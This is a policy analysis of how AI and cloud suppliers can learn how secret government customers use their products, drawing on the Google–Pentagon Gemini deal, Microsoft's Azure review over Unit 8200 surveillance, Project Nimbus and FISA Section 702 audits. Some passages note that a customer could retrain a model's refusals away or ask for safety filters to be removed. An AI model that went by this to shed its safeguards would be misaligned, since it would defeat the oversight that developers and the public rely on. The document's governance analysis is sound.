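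The duty to adjust filters may matter more than either clause. Bullock reads it as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful, and he notes that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can be lawful in some circumstances. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

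The same duty could also give Google some information about classified use. If the Pentagon asked it to stop blocking requests to identify faces in crowds, Google's staff would presumably wonder why, but a request to relax every filter at once would reveal almost nothing about the intended use.

### Where Gemini runs

Google said it was providing "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. When an ordinary customer uses Gemini through an API, the requests go to Google's servers, where Google can scan them.

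Managers used the phrase to reassure worried staff, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, considers the phrase misleading. An API determines how programs communicate, but it doesn't determine who can see the traffic. Turner doubts that a commander would send details of a secret mission to Google's ordinary servers. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure government computing cluster, where they answer requests without any connection back to the company.

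Google's product documents make this guess plausible. The company sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, for secret work. The government authorised a hosted version for top secret missions in 2024, according to Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Authorisation at Impact Level 6 followed in May 2025, and Gemini was available at both levels, according to Palmer's (2025) *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level*. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed a week before the April deal, lists Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and audit logging among the services authorised at Level 6.

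The system can run in a data centre that Google manages or at a military site. Google can therefore host it even when it is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to the rest of Google's cloud.

Google could observe the most in its own isolated data centre. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes infrastructure operators who fix faults, install updates, handle billing and monitor security alerts and logs. If Google's cleared staff did this work, they would probably know how heavily the Pentagon was using the machines and when something broke, but they would not necessarily see any prompts. Google controls access to the infrastructure, but the customer controls access to the work running on it and can manage its own encryption keys. An audit log may record who used a service and when without recording what they asked. The secrecy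 rules that bind OpenAI's cleared engineers would also apply to anything the operators learned.

At a site run by the customer, Google would see much less. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that someone downloads the software on a connected computer and carries it in on a portable drive. Google would know what it had supplied and billed for, and whatever the customer mentioned when asking for help. Google also sells a portable version in a rugged case that can stay disconnected indefinitely. Palmer mentions speech recognition, translation and text recognition on that device, but not Gemini.

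Google has not disclosed which arrangement the Pentagon uses. The phrase "including on Google infrastructure" suggests that Google hosts at least part of the service. Tom's Hardware reports that the negotiations covered new racks of graphics processors and the first use of Google's own AI chips inside classified facilities, because those facilities had little computing capacity. A mixture of Google-run and government-run sites seems likely.

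The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google's ordinary terms for air-gapped customers, apply its usage policies but rely on customers to promptly report any unauthorised use they discover. The Pentagon's terms may differ. Under the ordinary terms, an agency that thinks its use is authorised would have no reason to report it. The terms also forbid Google from accessing any version of its model that customers have retrained on their own data. If the Pentagon has similar terms, it could train a copy of Gemini to refuse fewer requests, and Google would have no right to examine the result.

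### When the supplier hands over the weights

Gemini can stay partly under Google's control even when it runs on a customer's premises. Dell, which sells servers for running it, says the model stays encrypted as it moves between the machine's main memory and its graphics processors. The encryption makes the weights harder for the customer to copy or alter, but it doesn't let Google see how the customer uses the model.

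Open-weight developers give up this control too, because they publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Google does this with its smaller Gemma models. It released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence three weeks before the Pentagon deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. An agency could download Gemma 4, carry it into a classified facility on a drive and run it on its own machines, so that every prompt and answer would stay on government computers.

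Google would have no account to suspend and no usage data to examine. It might not know that the agency had the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on. The agency would decide whether to install a classifier and who, if anyone, read its alerts. The model's trained refusals would still work at first, but the agency's engineers could weaken them with further training, without asking Google to adjust anything.

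There would also be no usage restriction to verify, because the Apache licence doesn't limit what people may use the software for. Another developer could attach a stricter licence to its weights, and the agency would then have promised to follow it. But the developer would probably learn of a breach only through a leak, an official investigation or the agency's own publications.

Anthropic could see little more of Claude on the Pentagon's networks than an open-weight developer could see of its own model there, but it knew who its customer was, negotiated terms with it and could decline to supply the next version. An open-weight developer may never have dealt with the agency, and it can't withhold a model it has already published.

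Because Gemma 4's weights are public, independent researchers can test what it refuses, which they cannot do with Claude Gov. But they would be testing the public version, and an agency may be using a copy it has changed.

### The case for refusing classified work

On the day Google signed the agreement, more than 600 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to reject all classified work. Many worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The signatories feared uses including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and argued that only refusing classified work could guarantee that Google had no part in such harms. "Otherwise, such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them," they wrote, as quoted in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.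 They also asked Google to disclose its current defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

A developer can verify a ban on all classified work much more easily than a ban on mass surveillance alone. It doesn't need any evidence from its customer to verify the total ban, because it can check for itself whether it has supplied a model. To verify the narrower ban, it has to find out what happens on a network it can't see.

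Refusing everything is simple, but it rules out translation and supply planning along with the uses the employees feared. Turner signed the letter because he thought refusing all classified contracts was better than having no limit, but he did not think it was the right limit. The Pentagon could also buy from another company. Turner accepts that it would have rejected stricter terms from Google and that xAI would still have supplied its models. This objection is weaker against the letter, which was about Google's responsibility rather than the Pentagon's total supply of AI.

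"Guarantee" is also too strong. Even if Google had refused the contract, the Pentagon could have run Gemma on a classified network without asking Google. To guarantee what the employees wanted, Google would also have had to stop publishing open weights, and even then it could not have recovered the copies already in circulation.

One of the letter's organisers said that classified work is "by definition opaque", according to The News International's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. However, inspectors general and congressional committees can have access that Google lacks. Someone who trusted those bodies to investigate properly could support a classified contract that Google could not check, but the signatories evidently didn't want to depend on them.

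Several employees later resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, wrote to colleagues that leaving had become "unavoidable", according to TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*. Turner left in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October. The last day for Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, was 20 October. She had been on leave since Google signed the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

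Kirsch told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use and "seems to have limited visibility" into it, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. He is right to be cautious. The resignations are good evidence that these people were sincere, since they gave up jobs many researchers want. They are weaker evidence about the contract or the deployment, because nothing public suggests that any of them worked on either.

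### Whether review before signing is enough

Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes checking them against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. It also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

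Google's review has stopped at least one project. On 11 February 2026, after advancing in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, the company told the government it was withdrawing. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web cites records seen by Bloomberg that linked the decision to an internal ethics review. The reviewers could judge the project because the Pentagon had said what it wanted to build.

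A contract for "any lawful government purpose" gives reviewers little to judge. Turner asks how Google can weigh the benefits of a deal against its harms when it can't know what the Pentagon will do with Gemini. Reviewers might correctly predict that analysts would use the model to summarise intercepted messages, but they could not know whose messages. Congress or the government's lawyers might change what counts as lawful after the review, and the contract would then permit uses that the reviewers never considered.

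The standard for the review has also become looser. Google's 2018 principles listed weapons and surveillance applications it would not pursue, so a reviewer could check a proposed contract against the list. Google removed those commitments in February 2025. According to EconoTimes, the current principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards and respect for international law and human rights. A reviewer can ask whether the Pentagon plans to provide human oversight, but only evidence from the classified network could show whether it did.

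The internal channels don't provide that evidence, because employees can report only what they know. Transformer reported that most of them learned about the contract from the news, and they would know even less about secret operations. A cleared engineer might know more but couldn't describe it in an ordinary ethics complaint. Liguori told the BBC that people feared retaliation and felt watched, and Google's stated policy doesn't disprove this. But even employees who trusted the channels couldn't report uses of Gemini that they couldn't see.

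Review before signing could also help because a developer has the most bargaining power before it delivers the model. Reviewers could make their approval depend on records of use, a right to question the customer, or inspections by someone with the necessary clearances. They could also approve named purposes and require a new review for each addition, though this would depend on the Pentagon reporting its uses honestly. Turner sent DeepMind's chief executive a proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms several weeks before the deal, but says the policy staff who received it never evaluated it. None of the reported terms gives Google a way to learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

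## Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of Azure

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists had reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance. Suppliers rarely act against a military customer over a secret use, but Microsoft did, without opening any of the customer's files.

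### Two reviews in 2025

Microsoft carried out its first review after employees and press reports raised concerns that the Israeli military was using its technology to target people in Gaza. In a statement of 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in the conflict, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, that the statement was also Microsoft's first public acknowledgement that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

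Microsoft admitted that it could not see either how customers used its software on their own servers or the ministry's "government cloud operations", which other companies supplied. But the use revealed in August was on Azure itself, so neither gap explains why the first review missed it.

On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers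 then helped build a segregated area of Azure for the unit. Several sources described the aim as storing "a million calls an hour". Three said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, while others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said it acted within international law. After publication it added that Microsoft had never helped it store or process data. This claim seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement in May that it provided the defence ministry with Azure cloud services.

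On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

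Smith did not name Unit 8200 or state outright that it had carried out mass surveillance on Azure. But according to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms by storing the surveillance data there. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025) summarises the Guardian's report.

By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian's sources, cited by GeekWire, said it moved its data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount stored in the Netherlands at up to 8,000 terabytes. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the military's operations had suffered no damage. The officials had an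 obvious reason to say so, but the unit did have seven weeks' warning. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to a report carried by SecurityWeek.

### What invoices and emails can show

Microsoft's reviewers looked at financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not at the ministry's content. Smith cited customer privacy as the reason. A hospital or a foreign government might hesitate to use a cloud whose owner opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation.

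Microsoft had useful records anyway because a cloud supplier charges for what customers use. To bill customers, it has to measure how much data they store and know which services they run and which data centre holds their data.

The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data stored in the Netherlands by July 2025. +972 Magazine equates this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, which is about 57 megabytes an hour. But the same space would hold nearly 4 million hours of drone video at 3 gigabytes an hour, so one can't tell from the total what was stored. The reporters also couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

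A storage total is more useful for ruling out a claim than for confirming one. If the ministry had kept only one terabyte in the Netherlands, that would have held about 350,000 three-minute calls at the same audio quality, too few for the Guardian's story to be right about that data centre.

The location of the data confirms a detail of the story but reveals little about what the data was for. The location mattered more legally. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European rules on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

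The choice of services reveals more, because a signals intelligence unit that buys a huge amount of storage along with transcription and translation is probably processing speech. Microsoft has not disclosed which AI services it disabled, though it has said it sold language translation to the ministry.

Staff messages can come closest to showing the purpose. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The papers on the 2021 meeting don't mention Palestinians, but an intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. The source said the managers were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

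Together, such records could make it very likely that a spy agency was storing huge numbers of recorded calls. They could not show whose calls these were, what legal authority the unit had for intercepting them, or whether an officer had used one to choose a target. To address this gap, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which does not mention what the ministry replied. A supplier that controls the service can act on a strong suspicion and leave the customer to explain itself. A customer with an innocent but secret explanation then has to choose between revealing the secret and losing the service.

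Customers also can't delete billing records. Unit 8200 could move its recordings out of the Netherlands within days, but Microsoft would still have the bills for storing them. A sharp drop in storage just after 6 August would itself be suspicious, though Microsoft has not said whether it found one.

### Why the first review missed it

The leaked documents were Microsoft's own, so the company must have had some of the evidence in its files in May. The second team's search was much easier because the Guardian had named the unit, the country and the type of data. Microsoft described the new allegations as "precise".

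The first reviewers may also have received incomplete answers. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), some Israel-based employees were veterans of Unit 8200 and seemed to understand the military purpose of the work. IHRB thinks "those who knew most told the least", and that this is partly why the review cleared Microsoft.

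Events in 2026 lend this some support. In May, Alon Haimovich left as head of Microsoft Israel after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. The investigation examined whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Several other managers reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the running of the subsidiary.

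Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. In its summary, the company said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, but it did not mention the departures. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the company's new measures include changes to how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. An Israeli employee with a clearance might break the law by answering headquarters' questions, so some who said little in the first review may have had no lawful choice. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon face much the same problem.

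Microsoft also promised tougher reviews before it signs national security contracts, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) notes, and it has opened a portal where employees can report concerns anonymously. The portal could have helped an engineer who suspected what the audio files were. But the measures don't include routine checks of billing records for signs of forbidden use, even though those records had helped confirm the Guardian's story. In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Amnesty International and other groups had asked for much more, including an end to all business that contributes to serious abuses.

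Microsoft remains a supplier to the ministry. In September 2026, Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* cited a finding by the news site Middle East Eye that the two had signed a software licence deal in 2024 that runs until 2027. The Israeli budget report on which the finding is based lists the price but not the software or the military units that use it. Microsoft's records might not show much more about the use of any software that runs on the ministry's own machines.

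### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could disable the services because it had an ordinary commercial relationship with the ministry. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that power in 2021, when they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that the defence ministry and the military are both customers, and that Google has played down the military's involvement.

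The contract forbids the two companies to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaches their terms, according to leaked Finance Ministry documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished an October 2025 investigation by +972. A company that suspended or restricted service would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms closely resemble the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard, but add a penalty for a supplier that restricts use.

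Under another reported clause, if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours of the handover. The amount is based on the dialling code of the court's country, so an order from the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Italy (+39) would mean 3,900. A court order is one of the few ways an outside investigator could obtain the data, and Israel would learn from the payment that someone was investigating.

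Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and it called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless" and refused to disclose the terms, but confirmed that both companies were under "stringent contractual obligations". In these replies, neither the companies nor the ministry denied the ban on suspension. Google's statement about its terms and policy could be true even if the ban exists, because a policy can apply to a customer without the supplier having any right to enforce it.

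The leaks continued in November 2026. Arab News' *Millions of Palestinians’ photos uploaded by Israel to Amazon facial recognition platform* summarises a Guardian report that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The department wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The documents indicate that Amazon knew about the decision, while its spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into customers' workloads. Both may be true, since a supplier can know that photographs are coming without seeing what the customer does with them. IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* notes that the files don't establish that Rekognition led to any particular arrest. The military declined to comment.

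Under the reported terms, Amazon would have little reason to investigate, because it could not suspend the service if it found a breach. The digital rights group EFF complained in April 2026 that neither Google nor Amazon had taken meaningful action over Nimbus and that Amazon had ignored its letters.

Microsoft's decision may have moved the surveillance to a supplier that can't object. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. Globes reports that defence units have since shifted much of their cloud work to those two companies.

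### From Azure to an air-gapped network

Microsoft would lack most of its evidence if Unit 8200 had used an air-gapped system at its own base. Microsoft ran the data centres, measured the storage, and had its engineers' documents on its own systems. On a classified network, the government would normally keep such records, though a developer that hosts the isolated data centre itself, as Google may do for the Pentagon, would have more evidence. Microsoft could also switch off the services remotely, which Anthropic could not do with Claude.

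Billing records would also reveal less about how a customer uses a general-purpose AI model than they did about Azure. A bill for Rekognition shows that the customer is analysing images, but a bill for Claude or Gemini could look the same whether the customer was translating manuals or profiling protesters. The amount of use would also be a weaker clue. Storing a whole population's calls takes thousands of terabytes, but a few thousand requests about protesters would not stand out in a day's normal traffic. Usage totals would be more likely to expose an agency that ran an entire archive of intercepted calls through a model.

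A developer could still ask for such totals in its contract, broken down by unit and month. The totals would give the developer evidence similar to Microsoft's without exposing any prompts. The Pentagon might reasonably object that a sudden rise in one command's use could reveal a coming operation.

Microsoft needed journalists to tell it where to look, even on a commercial cloud. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". Employee protests had led only to the first review, and a group of 60 investors had asked the company in July 2025 to re-examine its oversight, but neither gave Microsoft the precise facts the reporters supplied. According to The Decoder, the recordings had been on Azure since 2022, so detection took about three years. Publication also alerted Unit 8200, which reportedly moved the data before Microsoft acted.

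The story depended on sources inside both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. On a classified network, fewer of the supplier's employees would know how the customer used its product, and those who did could go to prison for telling a reporter. Leaks would still be possible, since intelligence officers spoke to +972 despite similar risks. But a leak is much more useful when the supplier can check it. Microsoft could compare the Guardian's claims with its storage records, whereas Anthropic had no usage records of its own to consult when a newspaper reported that US forces had used Claude in the Venezuela raid.

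## How the secret use of US surveillance powers has been audited

Microsoft learned what Unit 8200 was storing on Azure because people at the company and in Israeli intelligence talked to reporters. American surveillance law relies less on leaks and makes lawyers, auditors and judges with access to classified material responsible for finding breaches. The government has declassified enough of their work for outsiders to see who found which breaches and how long it took.

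The main law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each person. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect some Americans' messages incidentally, and they can search what they collect for an American's name, phone number or email address.

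Most of the recent audits concern these searches, which are much like the use of an AI model on a classified network. In both cases, an analyst types something into a secret system, and whether that is allowed depends largely on the analyst's reason.

### Who checks and what they can demand

An agency's own staff make the first checks. NSA lawyers must approve an American's phone number or email address before an analyst can use it to search the content of messages, and the FBI has had an Office of Internal Auditing since 2020. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check both agencies. They review every NSA decision to target someone, audit the FBI's searches and can ask an agent to explain a search. These lawyers are independent of the FBI, but both they and the bureau report to the attorney general.

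The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of eleven federal judges chosen by the chief justice. Each year, it reviews the government's rules under Section 702 for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information. The government must tell the court about every breach that officials identify. The court can then hold a hearing, order a remedy, or limit or end the government's authority. It usually hears only the government's side, though it can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy.

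Inspectors general can examine classified records and interview staff, but they can only recommend changes. Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's searches, and the inspector general's office published *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The reviewers interviewed 26 people. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined a voluntary interview. The reviewers decided not to try to compel him, mainly because he had held the post for only a few weeks of the period under review.

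The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, also makes recommendations. It published major studies of Section 702 in 2014 and 2023, and Congress wrote several of the 2023 recommendations into law the next year. The board's staff published another study in 2026. The intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress receive regular reports on breaches, but their greatest influence comes from Section 702's expiry dates, because the government must keep asking Congress to renew it.

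### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the court began ordering phone companies to give the NSA their call records every day. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating. The court allowed this only under strict rules, which the government had proposed. An analyst could search the records only with a phone number for which specific facts supported a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorism suspects.

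The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. Each day, software compared the list with the new phone records and notified staff of any match. According to a 2 March order by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), the list held 17,835 numbers on 15 January 2009, of which only 1,935, or about 11%, had met the legal standard. The court's rules required numbers to meet that standard before the initial comparison, but the NSA applied it only before anyone used the phone records to analyse a match further. The software had been making these forbidden comparisons since the programme's earliest days, more than two and a half years before.

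The breach came to light because lawyers from the National Security Division attended an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009 at which the alert list came up, according to a memorandum by the Department of Justice (2009). The lawyers asked the NSA to confirm in writing how the list worked. The department's notice to the court is dated 15 January.

The court could have learned of the problem much earlier, because it required a report on compliance with every request to renew the programme. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the standard. It gave a similar description in every later report until December 2008. An NSA lawyer had drafted the first version and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but those who knew the facts did not correct the error. The agency later admitted that nobody had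 a complete technical understanding of the system.

The NSA also said that some staff thought the rules covered only "archived" data. The court replied that this "strains credulity", since the NSA decided when to archive the records and could have avoided the rules by searching them first.

Other breaches came out around the same time. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which database they were using. The NSA changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then searched with another 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. In February 2009 an internal review found that a second automated tool had been making unapproved searches since 2006.

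In a separate case, the NSA discovered in January 2009 that a filter meant to prevent excess collection had not worked since the site opened in July 2008. A classifier inside a classified network could fail unnoticed in the same way, so someone has to keep checking that it works, and a supplier without access can't.

The court let the NSA keep collecting phone records but barred analysts from searching them without the court's permission in each case. Analysts could search for intelligence without permission only when there was an imminent threat to life, and the government had to report any such search by the next business day. The judge wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor such a large programme, but that it "no longer has such confidence" in the government.

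The court could impose a severe remedy once it knew the facts, but it depended on the government to provide them. It had ordered regular reports, but these misled it for more than two years. The Justice Department lawyers succeeded because they worked outside the NSA but could still hear its staff explain the system in person.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI receives only a small part of the Section 702 collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025. An agent who searches it must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information. Until 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

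Justice Department audits found few serious problems in the early years, but from about 2016 they found a sharp rise in improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an agent searched for a long list of names or numbers for a single reason. If that reason was inadequate, every search in the batch could be improper.

In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It also objected that the FBI did not require agents to write down why they were searching for information about an American. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required their staff to do this.

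In 2019, the FBI began requiring agents to give reasons for their searches, but agents could choose a reason from a menu, and the breaches continued. Audits in 2020 and 2021 found that agents had searched, without adequate grounds, for people arrested during the 2020 protests, people suspected of involvement in the attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Auditors also found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021. In over 90% of these, agents had not marked the search as being for an American, so it could go without the extra protections for such searches.

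Some of the improper searches were accidental. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent excluded it, so agents could search the data without knowing. In 2021 the FBI reversed this setting, required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and made agents explain in their own words each search for an American. From 2022 the deputy director had to approve searches for politicians and journalists.

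Internal audits suggest that the changes worked. In a sample of 2,159 searches from the year to March 2021, 82% met the legal standard, compared with 96% in a sample of 558 from July 2021 to March 2022. Both samples also included searches of data collected under other parts of FISA. If the FBI chose the searches randomly, the improvement is much too large to be due to chance.

In April 2024, Congress also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days. It banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. According to the fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI immediately suspends access to the raw data for staff involved in a breach of the rules, pending a review.

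The number of FBI searches for Americans fell dramatically. The figure for 2022 comes from *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the others are from ODNI, whose reporting years end in November:

- 2022: 119,383
- 2023: 57,094
- 2024: 5,518
- 2025: 7,413

The 2025 figure is 94% lower than in 2022 but 34% higher than in 2024. The figures only approximate how often agents searched. The FBI counts each search term once, however many times agents use it, but if a batch of 50 names includes one American, it counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

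Some of the fall may have come from agents avoiding proper searches. Staff told the inspector general that some agents had decided searches weren't worth the effort of going through the approvals and audits, and several worried that the FBI would miss a threat as a result. The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be making widespread improper searches, and that most of the remaining breaches were clerical errors such as typing mistakes. However, the review covered only one year under the new law, and the inspector general declined to conclude that the problems were permanently over.

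### Why auditors could find the breaches

The FBI's computers kept records of agents' searches, so an auditor could examine a search months later. Since 2018 the law has also required a record of each term used to search for an American. A log of prompts to an AI model would serve the same purpose if the auditor could get the complete log.

A log can show that an agent searched for 19,000 donors, but not whether there was a good reason to suspect them. To judge that, auditors needed the agent's explanation, which they could compare with the case file. A dishonest agent could invent a reason, but would then have a false statement on record under their own name. In the example of the phone location table, a written reason would help an auditor tell supply planning from the surveillance of protesters.

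Sampling worked because breaches were common. If 18% of searches are improper, a sample of 2,159 should contain nearly 400 of them. Rare breaches are much harder to catch this way, as in the example of OpenAI's classifiers. When the court noted the FBI's improvement in 2023, it warned that auditors had seen only a fraction of the searches and might have missed serious violations. The 2024 requirement to audit every search for an American largely fixed this problem for searches that the FBI had labelled correctly.

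Auditors also needed someone who could act on their findings. The FBI started requiring written reasons after the court's 2018 ruling and tightened its rules again after the court criticised the menu in 2021. Officials had a strong incentive to respond because the court had to approve their procedures every year. Even so, the judges have been reluctant to end a programme that the government calls vital. In 2009, they let the NSA keep collecting phone records despite finding that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

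An AI developer has a cruder version of this power if it can refuse to supply the next model. But a developer that refused might lose the customer, whereas the NSA can't seek approval from a different court.

### Searches missing from the logs

These audits depend heavily on what agencies record and report about themselves. The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's judgments about which searches were improper. The department audited every search that FBI staff had labelled as a search for an American, but could miss such searches when staff had not labelled them. An early mistake could therefore go unnoticed through several layers of oversight.

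The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found a similar weakness in a separate review of a type of FBI inquiry called an assessment (GAO, 2026). The FBI relied on staff to report their own breaches of the rules. It acknowledged that this probably produced an undercount, but had not examined whether other tools could find the unreported breaches.

The most serious gap in the Section 702 audits involved a tool for filtering search results. After a search, an agent could use a menu to narrow the results to messages involving a particular person, who might be American. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a commentary that favours the surveillance programme, explains that officials did not at first consider this a separate search. The Justice Department later decided that it was. The inspector general reported that the FBI had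 not tracked searches made with the tool.

The problem then reappeared with other filters. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises press reports that on 17 March 2026 the court, in a secret ruling, objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons and records. The court reportedly ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was appealing. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, cites reports that the NSA and CIA used similar tools and argues that all three agencies' published search counts for 2025 are therefore incomplete.

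When an agent has lawfully retrieved 500 messages, sorting them by sender can bring up everything an American wrote in them, which is just what the agent would get by searching for that person. There is still a reasonable case for the government's original view, because the agent may read all 500 messages anyway, and sorting could seem like a faster way of reading them.

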